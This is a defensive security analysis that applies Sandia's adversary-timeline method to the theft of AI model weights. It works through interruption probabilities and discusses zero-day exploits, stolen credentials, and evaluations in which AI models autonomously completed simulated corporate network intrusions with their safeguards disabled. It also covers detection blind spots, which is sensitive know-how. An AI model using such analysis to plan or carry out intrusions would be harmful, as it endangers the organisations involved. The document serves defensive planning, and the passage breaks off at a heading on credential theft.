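# When one exploit, stolen account or insider removes a barrier's delay: the limits of adversary timeline models for protecting AI model weights

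## What is an adversary timeline, and how is the probability of interruption calculated?

An adversary timeline is an ordered list of the steps an attacker must complete to reach a target, with a time for each step. The analyst compares these times with the time the defender needs to notice the attack and stop it. Engineers at Sandia, a United States nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the best-known version of the method in the 1970s to evaluate the fences, sensors and guards around nuclear material as one system. Their calculation produces the probability of interruption, which is the chance that the defender detects an attack on a given path and responds before the attack is complete.

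The calculation can use times and probabilities from any source. Later tools apply it to computer networks, and the networks that hold the most advanced AI models are an obvious place to try it.

### The target and the attacker

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, explains why a thief would target the weights before anything else an AI company owns. A thief who has the weights does not need to repeat the training, for which the report cites costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief also needs its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which the report estimates cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. The company's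 monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes their exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the defender's systems) easier to monitor and prevent. A model's architecture is harder to protect this way because an engineer can memorise it.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to withstand attackers in the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales in full.

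| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Level meant to thwart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
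| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. OC3 combines insiders and crime syndicates. Insiders have far less money and skill, but they start with access, and RAND judged that defending against either costs about the same. The wording of the security levels also grows more cautious toward the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

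*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, plans for the OC5 attacker, which it describes as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. Such an operation can spend most of its time on preparation that the defender cannot see. None of that preparation counts as delay. Delay is the time an attacker needs to get past a barrier once the attack has begun and could be noticed. A barrier is anything the attacker must get through or around, such as a wall, a login, a network boundary or an encryption key. An attack that took three years to prepare may therefore have a timeline of a few days.

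A state attacker can also get past a barrier without doing the work it is meant to require. A zero-day is a software or hardware flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several at a time. A credential is a password, key, token or session that proves to a system that its holder is authorized. An attacker can get one by tricking an employee, cracking a password or finding an exposed key. An insider is a person with authorized access, authority or knowledge who helps an attack, willingly or under pressure.

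### How Sandia turned fences and guards into one number

A site manager in the 1970s might have known that a fence takes two minutes to get through, that a camera detects three intruders in ten, and that the guards need four minutes to arrive. These facts have no common unit, so it's hard to tell from them whether to buy a better camera or a higher fence. Sandia addressed this problem with a method called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI). In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) presented the method as an evaluation that anyone could run on a programmable pocket calculator, but said it is useful only if the user can identify the attack sequences that matter and find data that fit them.

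The fullest early statement of the mathematics is in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It starts from the principle that, to stop a determined thief or saboteur, the response force must be notified while it still has time to arrive and interrupt the attack. The force must also be strong enough to delay the attacker until others can end the attack, but the report leaves the number of guards needed to other methods. The probability of interruption is therefore the probability that the force arrives in time, and the analyst has to estimate its chance of winning the fight separately.

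A footnote in the same report allows for alternatives to armed force, as long as they delay the attacker enough. This makes the method easier to apply to a network, where an engineer may respond by revoking an account or disconnecting a server. In both settings, response time is the time from detection to an action that stops the attack.

The procedure is close to what an analyst would do today. The user obtains a site layout, works out how an attacker might reach each target, chooses one path and marks the sensors and obstacles along it. The user then enters the probability of detection for each sensor, the probability that an alarm gets through, and the mean and spread of each task time and of the response time. The user repeats the calculation for other paths, and changes one input at a time to see how it affects the result. The 1978 programs were written largely to help with that last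 step. In earlier versions, the user had to retype every number after each change, while the new ones stored up to 25 tasks on the Texas Instruments machine and 22 on the Hewlett-Packard.

In 1985 Sandia National Laboratories moved the method to the IBM PC. Sandia's *PC EASI* describes menus for entering scenarios and graphs of how the result changes with each input. Sandia's *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a record of the software from the same year, states that the program evaluates a single path and that someone must make sure the most critical scenarios are included. For a complex site, it recommends first using a larger model to search for the weakest paths.

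The formula has hardly changed since 1978. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, opens with nearly the same sentences as the 1978 account of the mathematics. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes path analysis among the standard activities in its guidance on evaluating physical protection, along with scenario analysis and performance tests. The guidance covers some aspects of attacks that combine cyber and physical means, but otherwise leaves the assessment of computer security to other publications.

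### The formula

The calculation starts with the alarm. A sensor is of no use unless it picks up the intruder and the message reaches the people who respond, so Bennett and Sasser multiply the two chances:

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

Here P(D) is the probability of detection, P(C) the probability of communication, and P(A) the probability of an alarm. If a sensor catches 97 per cent of intruders and the communication link works 90 per cent of the time, the alarm probability is 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87. In 2014 JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, presented the same calculation as an event tree in which P(C) covers whether the guard interprets the signal correctly. By that definition, if an analyst monitoring a network closed a true alert as a false alarm, the mistake would count as a communication failure.

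Next comes the remaining delay, the time the attacker still needs when the alarm goes off. EASI places every sensor at the beginning of a task. If the alarm comes at the start of task i, and the attack has n tasks, then:

remaining delay at i = tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁ + … + tₙ

Tasks that the attacker has already finished do not appear in this sum.

The defender succeeds if the remaining delay is longer than the response time. With exact times this would be a plain comparison, but people vary in how fast they cut through a door or drive across a site. Bennett and Sasser treat the remaining delay and the response time as independent random quantities, each with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between the two then also has a normal distribution. Its mean m and standard deviation s follow from the inputs:

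m = mean remaining delay − mean response time

s² = variance of remaining delay + variance of response time

The chance that the response arrives in time, given an alarm, is the chance that this difference is above zero. A pocket calculator of 1978 had no convenient way to compute the area under a bell curve, so EASI uses an approximation that stays within about one percentage point of the true value:

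P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7m/s) / (1 + e^(1.7m/s))

If the mean remaining delay equals the mean response time, m is zero and the formula gives a probability of interruption of 0.5. If the mean remaining delay is one standard deviation longer than the mean response time, the probability is about 0.85, and if it is one standard deviation shorter, about 0.15.

With one sensor the probability of interruption is P(A) × P(R|A). With several, the analyst adds up the ways in which the first alarm can come:

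P(I) = P(A₁) × P(R|A₁)
 + [1 − P(A₁)] × P(A₂) × P(R|A₂)
 + [1 − P(A₁)] × [1 − P(A₂)] × P(A₃) × P(R|A₃) + …

Each term is the chance that no earlier sensor raised an alarm, times the chance that this sensor does, times the chance that the response still arrives in time. Only the first alarm matters, because it leaves the guards the most time, and if that isn't enough, a later alarm won't help.

### A saboteur, a camera and two locked doors

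The 1978 report illustrates the formula with a sample problem. A saboteur goes through the boundary fence, crosses open ground, forces a locked outer door, walks down a corridor, forces a second locked door and reaches a vital component. The response force needs 4 minutes on average, and an alarm gets through with a probability of 0.9.

| Task | Mean time (minutes) | Sensor at the start of the task |
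|---|---|---|
| Penetrate the fence | 2.0 | None |
| Cross the first half of the open ground | 1.0 | None |
| Cross the second half | 1.0 | Camera, detection 0.3 |
| Force the outer door | 3.0 | None |
| Walk to the inner door | 0.5 | Outer door sensor, detection 0.97 |
| Force the inner door | 3.0 | None |
| Reach the component and finish | 0.1 | Inner door sensor, detection 0.97 |

If the camera detects the saboteur, 7.6 minutes of work remain, and the guards are almost certain to arrive in time. The camera therefore adds 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, to the probability of interruption. The sensor on the outer door goes off with 3.6 minutes left, slightly less than the guards need on average. Because the saboteur's remaining time and the guards' response time both vary, the guards still arrive in time about 13 times in 100, and after the other factors are included, the sensor adds 0.08. The inner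 door's sensor is just as good, but it goes off with only six seconds left and adds almost nothing. The total probability of interruption is 0.35.

A mediocre camera thus contributes more than three times as much to the probability of interruption as two nearly perfect door sensors. When Bennett and Sasser raised the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability of interruption rose from 0.35 to 0.75. When they returned the camera to 0.3 and cut the response time from 4 minutes to 2, the probability of interruption was 0.91, because the outer door sensor now gave enough warning.

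When a sensor reacts only once a task is finished, as a door contact does when the door opens, the analyst counts it in EASI at the start of the next task. By then the saboteur has already spent three minutes getting through the door. If the door sensor reacted to the first blow instead, 6.6 minutes would remain, and the formula would give a probability of interruption of 0.91 with the original camera and response time and no change to the doors or guards.

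The fence contributes least. It delays the saboteur by two minutes, a fifth of the whole attack, but the result would be the same without it. No sensor watches the fence, so nobody is on the way while the saboteur is getting through it. A note in the report's instructions for one of the calculator programs gives the general rule that times before the first sensor are not part of the solution.

A second sample problem concerns theft, which is closer to the case of model weights. Unlike a saboteur, who is finished on reaching the target, the thief has to get the nuclear material and then carry it out through the building, across the open ground and past the fence. Because the inner door is also heavier, 9.2 minutes now remain after an alarm at the outer door. With the same average response time of 4 minutes, the probability of interruption is 0.91.

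### Timely detection and the critical detection point

Detection is timely if the delay remaining after it exceeds the response time. The critical detection point is the last point on the path where this holds. To find it, the analyst works backwards from the end of the attack, adding up the delays until the total exceeds the response time.

For the 1978 saboteur, with mean times, the point lies 4 minutes before the end, when he still needs another 24 seconds to get through the outer door. The door sensor would therefore detect him slightly too late. When the times vary, detection at the door sometimes leaves enough time to interrupt him, so the sensor still contributes a small part of the total probability of interruption.

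A defender needs detection before the critical detection point and delay after it. Detection beyond that point comes too late to stop the attack, and extra delay before it helps only if it comes after a sensor. Tsvetkov (2024) applies the same logic to nuclear facilities but replaces the simple averages with simulations. He models the response time and the intruders' task times separately for each scenario, finds the critical detection point, and then estimates the probability that the response will take longer than the intruders need to finish from that point.

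### Five steps to a weight store

The same calculation can be applied to a network, as in this small example with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. An attacker must complete five steps to copy a model's weights: break into an internet-facing service (A, 20 hours), get through the staff identity system (B, 30 hours), move into the research cluster (C, 40 hours), open the weight store (D, 60 hours) and copy the weights out (E, 10 hours). The defender has a 0.3 chance of detecting the attacker at the start of each step. Alarms always get through, so P(C) is 1, and the response takes 48 hours. Because all times are fixed, whether the response arrives in time depends only on which step triggers the alarm.

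| Step | Delay (h) | Remaining delay at start (h) | Longer than 48 h? | Chance that the first alarm comes here | Adds to P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: internet-facing service | 20 | 160 | Yes | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| B: staff identity system | 30 | 140 | Yes | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| C: research cluster | 40 | 110 | Yes | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| D: weight store | 60 | 70 | Yes | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| E: copying the weights out | 10 | 10 | No | 0.072 | 0 |

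The fifth column follows from the rule about earlier sensors. For the first alarm to come at C, the defender must have missed the attacker at A and at B, so the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147. The last column adds up to 0.76. There is a shorter way to the same figure, since detection is timely at four points and the attacker escapes only by slipping past all four:

P(I) = 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

The other 24 per cent of attacks succeed for one of two reasons. In 17 per cent of all attacks, the defender never notices anything. In 7 per cent, the alarm comes at E, and the response starts 10 hours before the attack ends but takes effect 38 hours after the weights are gone. Unlike a museum, which may get a stolen painting back, a company can't recall a copied file.

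The critical detection point falls inside step D, which runs from hour 90 to hour 150. The attack lasts 160 hours, so an alarm must come by hour 112 to be timely. In this example, detection can happen only at the start of each step, so the last useful chance is at hour 90, when the attacker turns to the weight store.

Changes to these invented inputs show what the result responds to.

| Change to the invented example | Steps with timely detection | P(I) |
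|---|---|---|
| None | A to D | 0.76 |
| Add 40 hours to A | A to D | 0.76 |
| Add 40 hours to E | A to E | 0.83 |
| Exchange the delays of A and D | A to C | 0.66 |
| Lengthen the response from 48 to 72 hours | A to C | 0.66 |
| Raise detection at E from 0.3 to 0.99 | A to D | 0.76 |
| Raise detection at A from 0.3 to 0.6 | A to D | 0.86 |

Adding forty hours of work at the start of the timeline does not raise the probability of interruption. If the defender detects the attacker at A, the attacker already has 160 hours of work left, far more than the response requires. If the attacker passes A undetected, the extra hours are over before the response begins. Adding the same forty hours at the end gives the defender enough time to act on an alarm that would otherwise come too late. Swapping A and D is perhaps the clearest case, because the probability of interruption drops by ten percentage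 points while the total delay stays at 160 hours. A defender who reports only the total would see no difference between the two designs.

So delay helps only after a detection. This is true of the method in general, and it limits what we can infer from a timeline's total length. If an attacker takes a year to get through a network and is never detected on the way, the probability of interruption is zero.

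The probability of interruption in the example also changes in jumps, because the times are fixed. It stays at 0.76 for response times from 48 to 69 hours, then falls to 0.66 at 70 hours, when step D no longer counts. If the inputs had a spread of values, as in the 1978 formula, D's contribution would shrink gradually as the response slowed.

### What the calculation takes as given

The formula is short because the analyst has to settle much beforehand, including the delays themselves. Bennett and Sasser describe the time to penetrate a barrier as a random quantity whose values depend on the attacker's resources, so each timeline applies to a particular attacker. The 60 hours at the weight store in the invented example would need a label from OC1 to OC5 to show which attacker they describe. On a physical site, people can measure such times, and the IAEA guidance includes sample test plans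 for the delay of a fence and for response times, among others. The bell curve is also an assumption. It suits a task whose duration varies somewhat between attempts, but it represents poorly a barrier that takes 60 hours in most attacks and no time at all in some.

The formula assumes independence in more than one place. It adds the variances of the task times, which assumes that how long one task takes is unrelated to how long the others take. It multiplies the chances of a miss, which assumes that one sensor's failure doesn't change the chance that the next one fails. In the invented example, the chance that all four sensors miss the adversary is therefore 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If the four sensors always failed together from the same cause, that chance would be 0.7 and the probability of interruption would be 0.3, even though each sensor would be as reliable as before.

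The detection probabilities are also inputs, and the result depends heavily on them. Bennett and Sasser make the user responsible for ensuring that each figure fits the particular sensor in its real environment, during the facility's normal operations and against the expected threat. They called this one of the penalties of a simple method. Their camera had a detection probability of 0.3, and using 0.8 instead changes the final result by 40 points.

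The timeline also assumes one continuous attack, in which each task starts as soon as the previous one ends. An intruder in a building has little choice but to work this way, since he can't wait inside for weeks. But an attacker in a network may be able to break into the first system, do nothing for weeks, and return when the security team is busy with something else. The formula has no term for this wait, and an analyst who counted it as delay would credit the defender with time that no barrier imposed.

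Finally, a probability of interruption applies only to the path it was calculated for. Before they begin their sabotage problem, Bennett and Sasser mention that the saboteur might try to enter on false credentials, with some chance that the entrance check would expose him. They assume instead that he sneaks in. Entering on false credentials would require a different list of tasks, with other sensors and times, so the 0.35 they calculated does not apply to it.

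## What does an unknown exploit do to a barrier's delay?

An attacker with a zero-day exploit can get past a barrier in seconds, while an attacker without it would take hours or days. Finding the flaw and writing the code to exploit it can take months, but the attacker can do that work in advance on a private copy of the software, where the defender has no sensor. Like any other preparation, that work does not count as delay.

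### Work done before the attack begins

A vulnerability is a bug that weakens a system's security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. To prepare an exploit for a weight store, an attacker finds out which software the store runs and gets a copy. They search the copy for a vulnerability, write an exploit for it, and test the exploit on a replica until it works reliably. A failed test crashes only the attacker's own machine. On the day of the attack, they run the finished exploit.

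*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), gives some idea of how long the preparation takes. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using data from an organisation they call BUSBY. Once BUSBY's developers had a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit. They finished almost a third of the exploits within a week and 71 per cent within a month, but one took 955 days. These times don't include the search for the flaw.

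Twenty-two days is 528 hours, more than three times the length of the invented five-step attack, but none of that time would appear in the attack's timeline. The fence in Bennett and Sasser's sabotage problem had the same weakness, because the saboteur spent two minutes there before reaching the first sensor. A site manager can put a sensor on a fence, but nobody can put one in the attacker's laboratory.

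This also makes delays hard to measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company hires testers to break into its weight store, and they need 60 hours, 50 of which they spend looking for a flaw. The 60-hour figure applies to an attacker who starts without a flaw, while one who found the same flaw last year needs 10 hours. An assessor using such a test should ask the testers to record the time spent finding the flaw separately from the time spent exploiting it.

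An exploit rarely removes all the time an attacker needs. Ablon and Bogart distinguish an exploit from an implant, the software that keeps the access open and uses it. After getting in, the attacker still has to work out what is there, reach the next system and copy the files. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the attacker starts with access and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that those steps would take a human 20 hours. An analyst should therefore remove only the part of a step's delay that the exploit replaces.

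Some flaws also let attackers avoid detection. The routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways at the edge of a network usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) call this a blind spot for defenders in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025. They counted 14 zero-days in such devices that year and think the figure is too low because of this blind spot. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install in the memory of these devices. It has remained in place for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the backdoor, they may no longer be able to tell how the attacker got in.

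An exploit that shortens a task in the timeline lowers the remaining delay at that step and at every step before it. A flaw that blinds the sensor at a step lowers the probability of detection there. An exploit against an edge device may do both, so the analyst has to change both inputs.

### The same exploit at different steps

The invented example shows how much depends on the position of the barrier. Suppose that the attacker has an exploit for the weight store and passes D in no time, while the 48-hour response and the 0.3 chance of detection at each step stay as they were. The remaining delays become:

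| Step | Delay (h) | Remaining delay without the exploit (h) | Remaining delay with the exploit (h) | Still longer than 48 h? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: internet-facing service | 20 | 160 | 100 | Yes |
| B: staff identity system | 30 | 140 | 80 | Yes |
| C: research cluster | 40 | 110 | 50 | Yes, by 2 hours |
| D: weight store | 60, now 0 | 70 | 10 | No |
| E: copying the weights out | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |

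Detection is now timely only at A, B and C, so the probability of interruption falls from 0.76 to 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. The sensor at D works as well as before, but its alarm leaves only 10 hours to respond.

The exploit also removes most of the defender's margin at C. The response could slow from 48 hours to 69 without changing the result if there were no exploit, but with the exploit, a response to an alarm at C is too late if it takes 50 hours or more, and the probability of interruption drops to 0.51.

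Other exploits against the same invented network have quite different effects:

| What the exploit does | Total delay (h) | Steps with timely detection | P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original example) | 160 | A to D | 0.76 |
| Removes A's delay, sensor at A still works | 140 | A to D | 0.76 |
| Removes A's delay and blinds the sensor at A | 140 | B to D | 0.66 |
| Removes B's delay | 130 | A to D | 0.76 |
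| Removes C's delay | 120 | A to D | 0.76 |
| Removes D's delay | 100 | A to C | 0.66 |
| Cuts D's delay from 60 hours to 40 | 140 | A to D | 0.76 |
| Cuts D's delay from 60 hours to 25 | 125 | A to C | 0.66 |

Removing all 40 hours at the research cluster does not change the probability of interruption, because the weight store still provides enough delay after every useful alarm. Removing 35 of the 60 hours at the weight store lowers the probability by ten percentage points. Three rows each total 140 hours, but one has a lower probability of interruption than the other two.

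An exploit at the internet-facing service matters only if it also defeats the sensor there. This is a realistic worry because defenders can't monitor edge devices well. Two exploits with the same effect on the result may therefore need different remedies. If the weight store loses its delay, the company needs a faster response or more delay near the end, but if the first sensor is defeated, the company needs another way to detect the break-in.

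The loss is only ten points because the company in this example has several other chances to detect the attack in time. If its only sensor were at D, the probability of interruption would be 0.3 without the exploit and zero with it. A defender who concentrates locks and alarms around the weights is more exposed to a single flaw there than one who also monitors the earlier steps. The example assumes that the exploit opens only one barrier, but one flaw may open several.

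### How long exploits last and how often attackers use them

Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lives for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, counting it as alive until its vulnerability becomes publicly known. A quarter did not last 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. With lifetimes this long, an attacker needs less luck to have a working exploit ready on the right day than if vendors found and patched most flaws within weeks, so a barrier is more likely to fail this way.

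They also compared the collection with publicly disclosed flaws to see how often somebody else found the same one. In a typical year, others found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection, and in a typical 90-day period less than 1 per cent. Over 14 years the overlap reached 40 per cent. None of the characteristics they tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was open, predicted how long an exploit would last. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws did not get fixed any faster than minor ones.

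An attacker who wants to be ready for a particular barrier therefore doesn't need many exploits. If each of two exploits has a 75 per cent chance of surviving for 18 months, independently of the other, an attacker who holds both has about a 94 per cent chance of still having at least one. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggest that a few vulnerabilities may be enough as a backup.

The data cover one organisation's stock of exploits and end in March 2016. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so the long lifetimes may partly reflect how well its own researchers chose their targets or kept their exploits secret. Software and the methods of finding vulnerabilities in it have also changed in the last decade. Although the data are good evidence that some exploits last for years, they are a poor guide to how long a new one would last today.

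More recent figures cover exploits that attackers used and defenders caught. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 90 in 2025, a record 43 were in products made for organisations, and about half of those were in security and networking products. They attributed at least ten to espionage groups linked to China and nine to criminals. Companies that sell surveillance tools to governments accounted for more of the attributed cases than state espionage groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking them.

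Ninety zero-days a year worldwide is a small number, but it includes only flaws that someone discovered and disclosed. Every zero-day in the 2025 dataset has since been patched. An exploit that a state used once, quietly, against one company would be missing. The count is therefore a minimum, and nobody can tell from it how many exploits attackers hold in reserve.

Mandiant also measures the time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It fell to −1 day in 2024 and to an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative average means that, for some flaws, exploitation began before the patch was released, so a company can install every patch on the day it appears and still be too late. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can lower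 the average a lot, so it doesn't show that most exploited flaws were zero-days.

In one of Google's cases, criminals using the name CL0P exploited Oracle's business software from at least 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available. Google began tracking their extortion emails to company executives in late September. Some victims may have first learned of the attack from an email about data they had already lost.

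### Would an attacker spend an exploit on this target?

An attacker who uses an exploit risks losing it. If the victim notices and reports the flaw, the vendor will patch it, and the exploit will stop working against other targets too. One might therefore expect attackers to ration their exploits, and an assessor might give a barrier some credit because defeating it puts an exploit at risk.

Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev's *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014) models how an attacker who holds an exploit chooses between using it now and keeping it for later. The choice depends on what is at stake now, the chance that the exploit remains usable after use (its stealth), and the chance that it remains usable if the attacker waits (its persistence). An exploit that is likely to be lost once used, but would otherwise stay usable for years, is worth saving for an important occasion. The work-averse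 attacker model of Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicts that people who attack many victims at once will keep using old exploits while enough systems remain unpatched, because a new exploit takes work and adds few victims.

Both models help to explain why most companies rarely face a zero-day, but they are less reassuring for a company that holds the weights of a frontier AI model. If attackers save their best exploits for the most valuable targets, that company is one of those targets. The thief needs the exploit to work only once, and the long exploit lifetimes that Ablon and Bogart found make it easier to save one for such a target.

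Building the capability from nothing is expensive. RAND estimated that one cyber weapons programme would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. Part of the problem is that software keeps changing. The same study found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. An OC4 operation on RAND's scale of attackers, with a budget of $10 million, could hardly pay for one such weapon by itself.

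But a state spreads the cost of the programme over many operations, as RAND pointed out in its 2024 report on model weights. Analysts often estimate an attack's difficulty by its price, for example by assuming that a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000. States routinely develop and maintain such capabilities and use them many times, so one more attack costs much less than building the capability did. A high price for the first use therefore gives little protection against a state that has already paid it.

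States may also get exploits without doing the research. Sella Nevo, that report's first author, gave two examples in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Chinese rules require researchers and organisations with a presence in the country to report vulnerabilities to the government, which, he said, passes them to its offensive cyber units. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to vendors, and read about new zero-days before anyone fixes them. But direct access to zero-days at scale was one of the subjects on which the experts RAND interviewed disagreed most.

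The argument from reuse works best for software that many organisations run. If an AI company writes its own weight store, a state's existing stock won't contain an exploit for it, and the attacker can't buy a copy to practise on. But Nevo's description of the industry suggests that AI companies seldom rely on their own code alone. He called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", with graphics processor firmware that usually goes unaudited and shared training software that depends on many other packages. Some of this software is documented as not meant for secure environments. Attackers may also obtain a company's private code. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, they went after intellectual property that may have included source code and development documents, which Charrier and colleagues think the attackers could use to find new flaws.

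An attacker's costs can make the use of an exploit less likely, especially against an ordinary target, but they don't add any delay. If the attacker uses the exploit, crossing the barrier takes no longer than if the exploit had been free.

### When a machine finds the flaws and carries out the attack

The evidence so far mostly concerns human researchers. In 2026, AI systems became good enough at finding flaws to change both how much it costs to prepare an attack and how long the attack takes.

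*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tests discovery more directly. Irregular gave OpenAI's model a security objective to reach on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted vulnerability and no path laid out. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the "easy" tasks, compared with 14 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI uses simulated networks to test whether models can carry out whole attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of one network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview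 was also the first model to solve a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easy to attack because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. A run that made a lot of noise at the third step but still finished counted as a success, although in an adversary timeline that noise would be the defender's best chance to interrupt the attack. The completion rates are evidence about how well models get past barriers, but they don't measure the probability of interruption.

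AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying it had not deliberately placed any route for the models to find. The attacker starts with a connection to the network but no password, and must obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain.

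In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run. It also reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

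In these runs the models did their research during the attack. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This work counts as delay because a defender in a real network could have noticed it. Even with the research included, the median attack by the faster model took less than a day. An attacker who could rehearse on a replica would presumably need less time for the real attack.

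Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. There was no security team or incident response, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches released from September 2026 onward, so the models may have used flaws that vendors had already fixed. A mistake in the router's configuration also let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outer hosts. The people who had spent months securing the network had not intended this small zero-delay path. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

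The price may matter as much as the speed. Both medians fall within the $1,000 budget that RAND gives to OC1, its class of amateurs. An amateur could not simply have bought the same result, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around Astra's cyber restrictions, the model refuses 91.5 per cent of requests. That protection applies only to models that a company controls, and Haigh expects openly available models to reach comparable abilities during 2027.

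There is less evidence so far of such attacks in practice. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. That assessment covers a period before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one of AISI's networks.

Timelines usually measure delays in human hours, which is a problem when an AI model carries out the attack. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but a model may need much more or less. If the model works faster than the person whose speed the analyst assumed, every task takes less time, including those for which the attacker has no prepared exploit.

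Suppose that, in the invented example, a machine speeds up steps A to D by the same factor, but copying the weights still takes 10 hours because connection speed limits it. The other inputs stay the same.

| Speed of the attacker at A to D | Whole attack (h) | Steps with timely detection | P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 160 | A to D | 0.76 |
| Twice as fast | 85 | A to C | 0.66 |
| Three times as fast | 60 | A and B | 0.51 |
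| Four times as fast | 47.5 | None | 0 |

If the attacker works twice as fast, the defender loses as much as from the exploit at the weight store. If the attacker works four times as fast, the attack ends half an hour before a response to the first alarm could take effect, so better sensors would not help. The invented company would have to cut its response time from 48 hours to less than 25 to get back to 0.76 against this attacker with the same barriers and sensors.

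## What does a stolen but valid account do to the timeline?

An attacker with a stolen account gets through a barrier as quickly as an employee would, because the barrier is working as designed, whereas an exploit makes it do something its designers never intended. The login system matches the credential to its records and admits the user, with no way to tell that the user is a thief. The login may also look as ordinary in the logs as an employee's.

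A stolen account also requires a different remedy from an exploit. Patching a flaw shuts out everyone who had an exploit for it, but when an attacker logs in with a stolen credential, there is no flaw to patch. The company has to find out which credential the attacker has and revoke it.

### What attackers steal

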